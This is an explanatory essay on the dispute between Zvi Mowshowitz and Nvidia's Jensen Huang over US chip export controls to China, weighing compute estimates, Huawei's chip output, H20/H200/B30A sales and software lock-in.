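# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Jensen Huang on China, chip export controls and AI doom

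## What Huang said in 2025 and where Mowshowitz replied

Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. In 2025 he argued publicly that American limits on selling those chips to China had failed and that China was very close behind in AI. He also said once that China would win the AI race. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI weekly in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks nearly all of this is wrong. He opposed each move to sell China stronger chips, at first arguing mostly with the White House and later with Huang by name.

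Huang came to the United States as a child who spoke no English. The Hoover Institution, introducing an interview with the journalist Stephen Witt, credits him with turning a maker of video-game processors into the most valuable company in the world. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, the host recalls that Mowshowitz went from the card game Magic to professional gambling and then to trading stocks, and that his writing on covid brought him new readers. Mowshowitz relies on specialists for hardware figures and quotes them at length.

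### What the controls restrict

The US Department of Commerce introduced the export controls in October 2022. A company needs a licence to sell China any chip above a certain performance level, and the government can refuse to grant one. midian182 reports in *Jensen Huang downplays fears over Nvidia chips being used by China's military*, on TechSpot, that these licences are hard to obtain and that the rule also covers Hong Kong and Macau. Separate rules cover the machines that make advanced chips.

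The aim of the export controls is to limit compute, the total computing power available for AI. Developers need compute to build a model from data (training) and to run the finished model for users (inference). The compute a developer gets in a month is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can do per second, times the seconds the chips spend doing useful work. A country with worse chips can therefore make up the difference with more of them, if it can make or buy them, power them and wire them together. Much of the disagreement between Huang and Mowshowitz is about whether China can do this. Huang points to China's cheap electricity, which would let it run many weak chips, while Mowshowitz points to how few chips it can get.

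The H20 is a chip that Nvidia deliberately weakened to fall under the export limits of the time. The H200 is an unweakened chip from the same generation, Hopper, with about six times the H20's computing power. The B30A, which was only a proposal in 2025, is a cut-down version of the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

In his October 2025 post *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, Mowshowitz quoted the B30A's rumoured specifications from Saif Khan, who had just published a report on the chip with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The B30A would have half the B300's processing power, half its memory bandwidth and half its price. A buyer with enough money and electricity could therefore get the same compute by buying twice as many chips. Khan estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equivalent cluster of B300s.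 He put each chip at more than twelve times the H20's processing performance and more than eighteen times over the existing control threshold. Mowshowitz had already disagreed with selling the H20, and he considered the B30A a far more serious matter because halving both its power and its price would do little to restrict such a buyer.

### Huang's statements and Washington's decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. At the end of that month Huang said at a technology conference on Capitol Hill that China was "not behind" in AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, which collects several of his remarks from the year, quotes a slightly weaker claim from an April conference, that China was "right behind" the United States in AI models, in "a long-term, infinite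 race". Huang has since alternated between saying that China is level with the United States and saying that it is a close second.

On 21 May, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, Huang told reporters that on balance "the export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He argued that the controls had given talented and determined Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up their own development, and that Chinese researchers would use Chinese chips if they could not get enough of Nvidia's. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent when Joe Biden took office to 50 percent. The April licence requirement had also contributed to a $5.5 billion charge on inventory that Nvidia could no longer count on selling.

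These figures show that the controls hurt Nvidia, but they are weak evidence on whether the controls failed. If a government forbids a company to sell its best products in a country, the company's share there will fall whether or not local rivals have become competitive, so one would expect the drop from 95 to 50 percent under a successful policy as well as a failed one. Some of the drop may also predate the controls, since the comparison starts when Biden took office in January 2021, nearly two years before the first ones. To show that the controls backfired, one would need to compare how much compute China has now with how much it would have had if the sales had continued.

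In July the administration changed course and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Huang meanwhile played down the security worry, telling CNN that China's armed forces could not rely on American technology, so "we don't have to worry about it", as midian182 quotes him. In August he also pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and that most of the leading open-source models (models that anyone may download and run) came from there.

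Huang's best-known phrase dates from September, when he said on the BG2 podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States and called it a "formidable, innovative, hungry, fast-moving, underregulated" competitor. midian182, in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls China "nanoseconds behind" the US in chips*, took him to mean the chip industry, where other observers put the gap at several years and some at a decade. Huang used the phrase again in November, this time about AI in general. That claim is easier to defend, since a country can have good models and poor chips.

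Huang sounded calmer at an Nvidia conference in Washington in late October. He said America could lose the race, but that "we are well ahead today." Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping that week, and people in Washington expected the B30A chip to come up as a possible concession. The two leaders met but made no deal on the chip.

On Wednesday 5 November, about a week after describing America as well ahead, Huang told the *Financial Times* on the sidelines of its conference in London: "China is going to win the AI race." His reasons had little to do with export controls. He said American states were considering rules that might add up to "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that ran Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. He also blamed Western "cynicism", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025). Later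 that day he sent Axios a softer statement, which said that China was again "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

The prediction did not help Huang right away. On 7 November the administration formally moved to block sales of the B30A. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He said the deal excluded the newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation. The same day, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a case about smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China.

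### Three claims that come apart

Huang tends to run his points together, but they need different evidence and do not all support the same policy.

The strongest argument that the controls backfired concerns the long run. In this account, Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips must buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, whose products they would otherwise ignore. The orders pay for research, engineers learn to work with the new chips, and after some years America has lost both its customer and its lead. Someone who thinks of AI as an "infinite race" will care much more about this than about delaying China by two or three years. Mowshowitz gives the delay more weight because he expects the decisive developments within those years. Much of his disagreement with Huang about chips is therefore about how soon AI will become overwhelmingly important.

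Whether China is close now depends on what one measures: models, researchers, chips or total compute. Huang's claim that it is close also fits poorly with the policy he wants. If China is only slightly behind while short of compute, more compute might be what it needs to catch up. Huang said in 2026 that China already has enough compute, but that makes it harder to see why Chinese companies would want his chips so badly.

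Huang predicted that China would win the AI race, then softened the prediction within hours. Taken at face value, it is an argument for building American power plants and against having fifty sets of state rules. Selling China better chips would not help with either problem.

### Mowshowitz's replies

In May 2025, the month of Huang's "failure" remark, Mowshowitz published two long posts on chip diffusion, the question of which countries may have American AI chips and under what safeguards. In both he argued against David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the second dealt with a deal to sell large numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The posts were not replies to Huang, but they contain the premise of everything Mowshowitz later wrote against him. Mowshowitz argued that the supply of advanced chips is more or less fixed and that American companies have the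 money to buy all of it, so each chip that goes abroad is one that an American company does without. He cared about who gets to use the chips. Nvidia's market share, the figure Huang offered in Taipei, worried him only as a shareholder in Nvidia. He allowed that Gulf money would matter a lot more if the supply was not fixed, and that he might be misjudging how important or reliable the two countries were as partners.

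Later that summer, Mowshowitz discussed the H20 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. By then China had been turning the chip down, which was puzzling. He counted the American decision to sell it among the policy mistakes that had made him more worried about AI, even though AI progress had led him to expect the most powerful systems slightly later than before.

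The B30A post followed in October, on the eve of the Trump–Xi meeting, and does not name Huang. Mowshowitz addressed the White House and, for most of the post, accepted its goals of beating China and keeping American models ahead in the market. He argued that even on those terms the sale would be "madness", because it could quickly bring China level in compute, while Huawei would make as many chips as it could whatever America did. The point about Huawei directly answers the backfire claim. If China is already making as many chips as it can, with state support, then neither American sales nor American refusals can change its pace. This is a strong reply if the premise holds. It applies less well to the early years of the controls, when Beijing was still deciding how hard to push. Huang had those years in mind when he talked about spirit and government support.

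Mowshowitz added his own larger concern only near the end of the post: if China had equal compute, all sides would race more recklessly to build human-level AI and beyond. Some readers objected, including a European commenter who could not see how China would be any more reckless than the United States already was.

Mowshowitz answered the November remark directly in his weekly roundup of 13 November. He wrote that Huang was changing his story and called "nanoseconds behind" "Obvious Nonsense", a label he keeps for claims he thinks no informed person could believe. He added that Huang had named cheap energy as China's great advantage, yet wanted to sell China the one thing it lacked to exploit that advantage. Mowshowitz did not measure the gap there, so he did little more than contradict Huang's claim that China was close behind. His argument against selling the chips is good, since it draws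 the opposite conclusion from Huang's own premise.

Mowshowitz covered the December H200 decision in a separate post and at the start of his weekly roundup. He wrote in *AI #146* that sales at scale would let China "make up a substantial portion of its compute deficit". In the longer post, his ranking of the options was more measured than his tone. He considered selling the H200 much worse than selling the H20 but much less bad than selling the B30A. He could see only two ways the decision might not turn out to be terrible, which were that China might refuse the chips or that the chips might contain a secret means of remote control, for which he had no evidence. Asked whether there was a serious case for the sale beyond the general benefits of trade, he answered, "Essentially no." That answer was too quick, because one reader raised an argument the post had not addressed, that China has less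 reason to go to war over Taiwan, the source of most of the world's advanced chips, if it can buy good chips.

By January 2026 Mowshowitz had become blunter, and the contents list of his *AI #151* includes the entry "Huang lying". Three months later he was more careful, and his judgment then does not fit very well with the earlier one. He wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that Huang makes self-serving arguments but had not in the past made provably false factual claims, and had "mostly" avoided them this time too.

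That April piece is Mowshowitz's longest reply to Huang. It responds to an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang* (Patel, 2026), which spent nearly forty minutes on whether Nvidia should sell chips to China. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Huang had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the controls began, and almost none had really raised the subject.

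Patel asked whether it would be dangerous if a Chinese company could be first to train a model like Mythos, which its maker, Anthropic, had held back from general release because it was so good at hacking. Huang replied that Mythos had needed only a fairly ordinary amount of computing capacity, and that China had plenty. Mowshowitz granted that Huang was probably right that China accounts for 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and half of its AI researchers. But he denied that these figures supported Huang's case, because mainstream chips are not AI chips and a headcount of researchers is a poor measure of talent. His main complaint was that Huang made conflicting arguments. Huang claimed that Nvidia's chips are far better but that China does not need them. He also claimed that America is so far ahead that a few sales cannot matter, but that without those sales it gives up the world's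 second-largest market.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* made the same complaint that week, comparing two of his premises. Huang said Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips "because our chips are better", but also that the compute for a model like Mythos is "abundantly available in China". Both could be true, since a company can have enough bad chips to train one model and still want good ones. But the good ones would then let it do more, and Patel was asking whether it should be able to.

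The economics blogger Noah Smith thought Mowshowitz's analysis very good. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) started from the premise, stated in his subtitle, that the controls are holding Chinese AI back, the opposite of what Huang had said in Taipei eleven months earlier. He asked readers whether America should keep the controls.

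## Estimates of chips and computing power: how far behind is China?

Smith's premise is true only if Chinese AI companies are short of compute, but Huang told Patel that they have plenty. He pointed to China's 60 percent share of mainstream chips and to data centres there that are "fully powered, sitting empty". He argued that a company can make up for Chinese chips being weaker than Nvidia's by linking four or ten times as many. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also said that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, had just had its biggest year ever and shipped millions of chips.

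Mainstream chips go into things like cars and appliances, and Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress objected that one should count operations per second. Patel had put China at about a tenth of the United States by that measure. Patel also argued, as Mowshowitz had in November, that China's spare electricity is a reason not to sell it chips. A chip sent there could be used immediately, while a buyer in the United States may first have to wait for power and permits.

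Nobody has a full count of either country's AI chips, but a tenth looks about right. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, gives 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States in March 2025 and 110,000 for China. Those numbers come from the research group Epoch AI and cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's clusters by performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, also drawing on Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. Chinese chips perform fewer operations per watt, so China's share of operations is presumably lower. These estimates imply a much smaller American lead than the "100x more than anywhere else" that Huang claimed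 later in the same interview.

Mowshowitz also claims that China had about as much compute as the United States before the controls. He gives no source, and he is probably wrong. The nearest figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, which was 26 percent according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the report by Khan and his colleagues that Mowshowitz had quoted on the B30A. At that share, China could have matched the United States only if American buyers also took about a quarter and the rest of the world took half, and this leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself. Even if the two countries had been level, the controls would not explain the whole gap, because American spending soared over the same years. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in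 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why Huawei makes so few AI chips

Most of Mowshowitz's numbers on Huawei come from a report by the Institute for Progress. The Institute took five estimates of Huawei's output in 2025, from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and the US Department of Commerce, and converted each into the number of B300s with the same processing performance. The results run from 40,000 to 146,000. American companies made the equivalent of 3.67 million, a figure the Institute worked out from Nvidia's revenue and its share of chip-packaging capacity. Huawei therefore produced between 1 and 4 percent as much processing performance as American companies.

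The Institute wants tighter controls, as do Stapp and several others whom Mowshowitz quotes, so its scenarios deserve close scrutiny. Its position matters less for the estimate of Huawei's output, because five outside sources agree that the output was small. Mowshowitz seems to have misstated the Institute's figure in April, when he wrote that Huawei could match 1 to 4 percent of China's market demand. The Institute had compared Huawei's output with American production, which is much larger than Chinese demand.

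Huawei has trouble with both main parts of an AI chip. One is the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Institute's sources put the yield, or share of dies that work, at 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend chips, against a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. America and its partners also have 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced dies. Assuming yields of 60 percent for Nvidia and 12.5 percent for Huawei, the Institute estimated an effective gap in capacity of 170 to 180 times.

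The other part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the die and feed it data. Without HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China made almost none in 2025, and Huawei relied on foreign parts. Every known teardown of Huawei's AI chips had found dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's, and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled these parts before the US tightened its export controls.

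Epoch AI's newer estimates are somewhat more favourable to Huang. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, so Huang's talk of millions was generous, but he is right that output is growing fast. The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or roughly 230,000 B300s, well above the 62,000 to 160,000 the Institute had forecast for the year. But Nvidia has also beaten the Institute's forecast. Epoch AI expects it to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would put Huawei's output below 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at 6 percent on the assumptions most favourable to Huawei.

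Huawei may also struggle to repeat its 2026 output. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the chips use foreign memory left over from earlier stockpiling and smuggling, 750,000 use slower memory that limits their uses, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Projections for 2030 are less favorable to Mowshowitz's argument. In a scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of what Nvidia makes now. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but someone who sees an "infinite race", as Huang does, could reasonably worry about Huawei reaching that size.

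### Two weaker chips for one strong one

Huang's idea of using more chips works well when the weaker chip is also cheaper in proportion. The B30A is the clearest case. Since it was to have half the B300's performance, two would do the work of one. The Institute had reported prices of about $22,500 and $53,000, which makes the pair slightly cheaper than the chip they replace. The extra cost comes from everything around the chips. Two eight-chip B30A servers would cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server. With twice as many chips to connect, the network would cost twice as much, while the electricity bill would come to about 0.8 times the original. In a typical training cluster, servers make up 71 percent of the cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent:

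0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

That is where the "about 20 percent more" comes from. A government that wanted such a cluster could easily pay the difference. The server prices and power use are guesses based on the H20 and H200, since no B30A was on sale, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Huawei's chips provide much less computing power for the money than Nvidia's. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion, so it takes nearly seven Ascends to match one B300. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300, so those Ascends would cost about $135,000. The Institute also found that Nvidia's best server system did 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's 2025 system. China has the money and certainly has the electricity, but it can't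 make enough chips. At its present mix of products, Huawei would need about 39 million chips to equal Nvidia's compute output for 2026. Even at ten times its actual output, the top of Huang's range, Huawei would produce less than 40 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huang's argument is stronger for a single large system, and Patel had asked him about training a single model. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on such systems. Huawei already links 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and plans a system of 8,192. In the larger system, distant chips share links that may be congested, so the gain depends on the task and on good software. For running models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed, the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, may match the B300's performance per dollar. China could probably build a few very large clusters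 this way, but it would still have far less compute for everything else its companies want to do.

Power alone has not closed China's gap in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Ben Cottier estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The report is part of Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is growing quickly, and had half as much compute in May.

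Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance. It has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and a projected 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Huang is right that China can build and power such sites, but even at its projected size, this one would have only about a third of the computing power Colossus 2 has today.

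### What sales would change

The Institute modelled how B30A sales would affect the American lead in compute from chips made in 2026. Its results depend on how much China buys, and on whether manufacturers can make extra chips for China (flexible supply) or must take them from other customers (fixed supply).

| What happens in 2026 | US lead, flexible supply | US lead, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
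| Ban, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, with smuggling | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6x | China leads, 1.1x |

Mowshowitz repeated the two ends of this range in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, and both are unlikely. The 31-fold American lead assumes perfect enforcement, and smuggling at the 2024 rate would cut it by nearly two thirds. The Chinese lead assumes that China supplies 45 percent of the American industry's AI chip revenue, including that of companies like Google that normally rent out their chips instead of selling them. The middle rows are more believable and still bad enough to support Mowshowitz's argument. All the figures exclude chips the two countries already have, so total compute would shift more slowly.

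For the H200, which Trump did approve, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates an American lead of 21 to 49 times with no sales and no smuggling. Unrestricted sales would shrink that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times (the body of the report gives 1.3 instead of 1.2). The range is wide partly because nobody knew how much China would buy. The lead also depends on whether American companies learn to use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips can do and the H200 can't. A training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s, so the H200 is a worse deal for China than the B30A, though still a good one.

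The number of H200s sold matters a great deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguished between sales of a few hundred thousand and sales of several million. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculated that selling China three million in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Mowshowitz also repeats his objection to the Gulf deals, that each chip sold abroad is one fewer for American companies. Suppose the industry makes eight chips, and six go to American buyers and two to allies. If China then buys four and nobody can make more, the Americans are left with three and the allies with one. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and HBM did limit AI chip production in 2025, and the H200 competes with Blackwell chips for both. Huang agreed with Patel that there is a shortage.

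The table suggests that this objection matters less than Mowshowitz thinks, because most of the fall in the American lead comes from the chips China gains. When China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, the lead falls from 31-fold to 4-fold even if no American buyer loses a chip. If supply is fixed and American buyers do lose chips, the lead falls only slightly further, to 3.3-fold.

The objection would also lapse once Nvidia could fill every order from America and its allies. Huang told Patel that the industry can clear any bottleneck in two or three years if it sees the demand. Mowshowitz proposed a compromise in which Nvidia would serve Western buyers first and Washington would then consider letting it sell the surplus, but he says Huang strongly opposes any such deal. A lack of electricity could end the chip shortage sooner, because American companies that couldn't power new chips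 would lose little if those chips went to China. The objection was always weak for the H20s that Nvidia had already built for China, since the company wrote down much of that stock when it lost its buyers there.

### The gap between the models

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Huang mentions most often, has repeatedly said that it needs more compute. The New York Times' *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, an opinion essay from December 2025, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive called access to chips the company's biggest impediment in 2024. When DeepSeek released a new model late in 2025, it acknowledged that the model lagged behind American ones and said limited compute was the main reason. DeepSeek has some interest in blaming its hardware, but others in China were saying similar things. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in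 January 2026 that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* quotes similar statements from Chinese state media.

The performance of Chinese models is Huang's best evidence. The *US vs China* dashboard cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Nearly all of that narrowing happened under export controls. The exact figure is only a rough guide, because a public leaderboard leaves out models that companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Still, the trend makes it hard to argue that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind.

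Mowshowitz replied in his weekly roundup *AI #143* that a country can follow fast without being about to lead. This makes sense, because leading takes more compute than following. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and much research consists of trying things that don't work. A follower can see what worked and skip many of those experiments. Once it catches up, it has to run its own, and having a tenth of the compute becomes a much bigger handicap. But a narrowing gap is consistent both with China being about to overtake and with it always staying a few months behind. If a Chinese company reached some major new capability first, that would be much better evidence for Huang.

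Chinese chips are also becoming more useful, which supports Huang. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began its answers in under a third of a second and then produced about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second. DeepSeek chose the sample and did not disclose how many chips it used. Still, this is a commercial service, and it makes Mowshowitz's dismissal of Huawei look dated. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026; Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster) call Huawei's software and tools "already mature and well developed". But they also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification.

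Training a model is harder than running one. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check this and other claims. If it is true, Huang was right that China can train a large model without Nvidia.

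DeepSeek seems more cautious. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the chips would provide roughly as much compute as Horinger has now. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them, and DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them.

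## Buyers' behaviour: do chip sales keep China dependent on American technology?

DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips is close to what Huang warned about. In April 2026, while he still ran Nvidia, he told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. Mowshowitz replied that it doesn't matter which hardware one model runs on slightly more efficiently. Huang and Mowshowitz disagree about whether a country that buys American chips comes to depend on them.

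### How a ban could cost America the market

Huang argues that a ban would backfire by sending Chinese buyers to Huawei, which would improve with the help of their orders and engineers. He also expects America to lose customers in countries it never meant to restrict. In his account, Chinese developers will design their models to run best on Huawei's hardware. Many of those models are free to download, so a company in the Middle East or the global south that wants to use one will buy Huawei's chips.

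This depends on software being hard to move to other chips. A developer who writes for Nvidia's chips uses CUDA, a platform of programming tools and ready-made routines. To switch, engineers have to replace the routines, test everything again and tune it until it runs fast. Huang cites two instruction sets (the basic commands a processor understands) as precedents: x86, used in most personal computers, and Arm, used in most phones. x86 dates from 1978 and has outlived many rivals because so much software exists for it. When Patel asked whether models can easily change chips, Huang said no. "I am the evidence," he said, offering Nvidia's own success as proof.

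He also describes AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He thinks all five must succeed, and he asked Patel why one layer should lose an entire market to benefit another. Like Nvidia, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has argued for selling China the H200.

The precedents for lock-in are weaker than they look. Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to Arm chips in 2020, and wrote translation software so that old programs kept working. Lock-in is strongest when thousands of small software makers would have to move and nobody can organise them. But AI computing has a few enormous buyers. Five cloud companies provide about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and they can afford to write their own routines. China has a handful of big technology companies and a government that can tell them what to buy.

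### How hard is it to change chips?

Mowshowitz's main example is Anthropic, which runs the same models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. He thinks the efficiency lost by switching is usually moderate, and that AI will do more and more of the conversion work. Huang answered that "a lot of work has to go into that change" and that Anthropic is "a unique instance, not a trend".

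Huang has a point here, because Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early and had every reason to help it use their chips. Mowshowitz concedes that switching to other chips may require long-term investment, large scale and deep familiarity with those chips from the start. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the scale and the engineers. DeepSeek, a smaller company, failed to train a model on Huawei's chips but now serves customers on them, which suggests that it is much easier to switch chips for running a model than for training one. A small company in a poorer country could not make either switch alone, but if it uses an open model, someone else only has to convert the model once and share the result.

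Even a large loss of efficiency might not change which chip people buy. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950. If a model tuned for the Ascend ran 30 percent slower on the B300, the B300 would still offer about 2.4 times as much performance per dollar. A 30 percent loss could change the choice for buyers who want to run models, because the best Ascend may already match the B300 per dollar for that use.

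The difficulty of switching affects Huang's argument in another way. If switching is easy, Chinese models tuned for Huawei do Nvidia little harm, but Chinese companies that buy Nvidia chips can also leave as soon as Huawei has enough to sell. If switching is hard, sales do keep buyers dependent on Nvidia, but Chinese developers who started on CUDA should then be slow to leave even under a ban.

### Whose tech stack would it be?

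Officials who favour selling chips talk about an American "tech stack", meaning chips, software, models and applications treated as a single national package. Mowshowitz objects that an Nvidia chip in China would run on Chinese energy and serve Chinese models and applications. If the data centre is also Chinese, then so are four of Huang's five layers. Huang told Patel that it would be bad news if models around the world ran best on non-American hardware. Mowshowitz took this to mean that if a Chinese company built the world's best model, Huang would count it as an American win as long as it ran best on Nvidia's chips. That is a fair reading, because Huang called a model that runs best on American hardware "good news" regardless of who had made it.

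A better defence of the sales is that dependence gives America leverage, since it could threaten to cut China off in a crisis. But chips already delivered would keep working, and Chinese officials can see the plan, which gives them good reason to limit purchases. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

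Huang's argument works better for third countries, where a buyer might well take American models along with American chips. Mowshowitz has granted that it makes some sense for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, although he thinks Huawei has too few good chips to offer them. In April he asked what had happened to all the foreign Huawei data centres that Sacks had warned about. That's a good reply for now, but it depends on Huawei's shortage, which may not last into the 2030s.

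Washington has meanwhile made some of these markets harder to supply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. If Huawei ever has chips to spare, buyers in these countries could turn to it, as Huang fears.

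### Does Huang contradict himself?

Mowshowitz complains that Huang says China doesn't need Nvidia's chips and also says that selling them would keep China on CUDA. These claims are more compatible than he allows. Nvidia only has to worry about Chinese buyers leaving CUDA if they have an alternative. Likewise, a ban could hardly backfire by building up Huawei unless Huawei's chips were good enough for those buyers to use.

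Huang's argument is weak on the quantity of chips. He insisted to Patel that Huawei would replace whatever Nvidia didn't sell. If so, each Nvidia sale would take an order from Huawei and leave China's total compute about the same, which would be an excellent deal for America. But that would require Huawei to have chips that it can't sell.

Mowshowitz argues that Nvidia and Huawei can both sell everything they make, so sales to China now would add to its compute without slowing Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies want ten units of compute and Huawei can make three. Under a ban, they have three. If Nvidia sells them five, they have eight, and Huawei still sells all three of its own. Nvidia's sales would reduce Huawei's only once Huawei could make more than five.

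Huang's best answer would probably be that factories take years to build, and that investors in Chinese memory or chip plants would hesitate if they expected Nvidia to come back. Mowshowitz responds that Beijing would step in to protect Huawei as soon as Nvidia's sales threatened it, so "you only get to make sales that are a mistake." He adds, more speculatively, that China would use AI built on Nvidia's chips to design better chips of its own, so withholding Nvidia's chips might even help America in the long-run chip market.

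### What Chinese buyers did

In the summer of 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied, and China refused the chip. Mowshowitz has since attributed China's restrictions on Nvidia to its desire for self-sufficiency, a goal he thinks sensible but would weigh less heavily against others. The refusal supports his claim that Beijing will back Huawei whatever America sells. It also supports Huang's claim that the controls drove China away, because Washington had stopped and restarted sales within months, making the supply unreliable. Because the H20 was a weak chip, China gave up fairly little by refusing it.

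The H200 was a harder choice, because Chinese chipmakers had nothing to match it. Washington began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also found few shipments, even as the group of licensed buyers grew.

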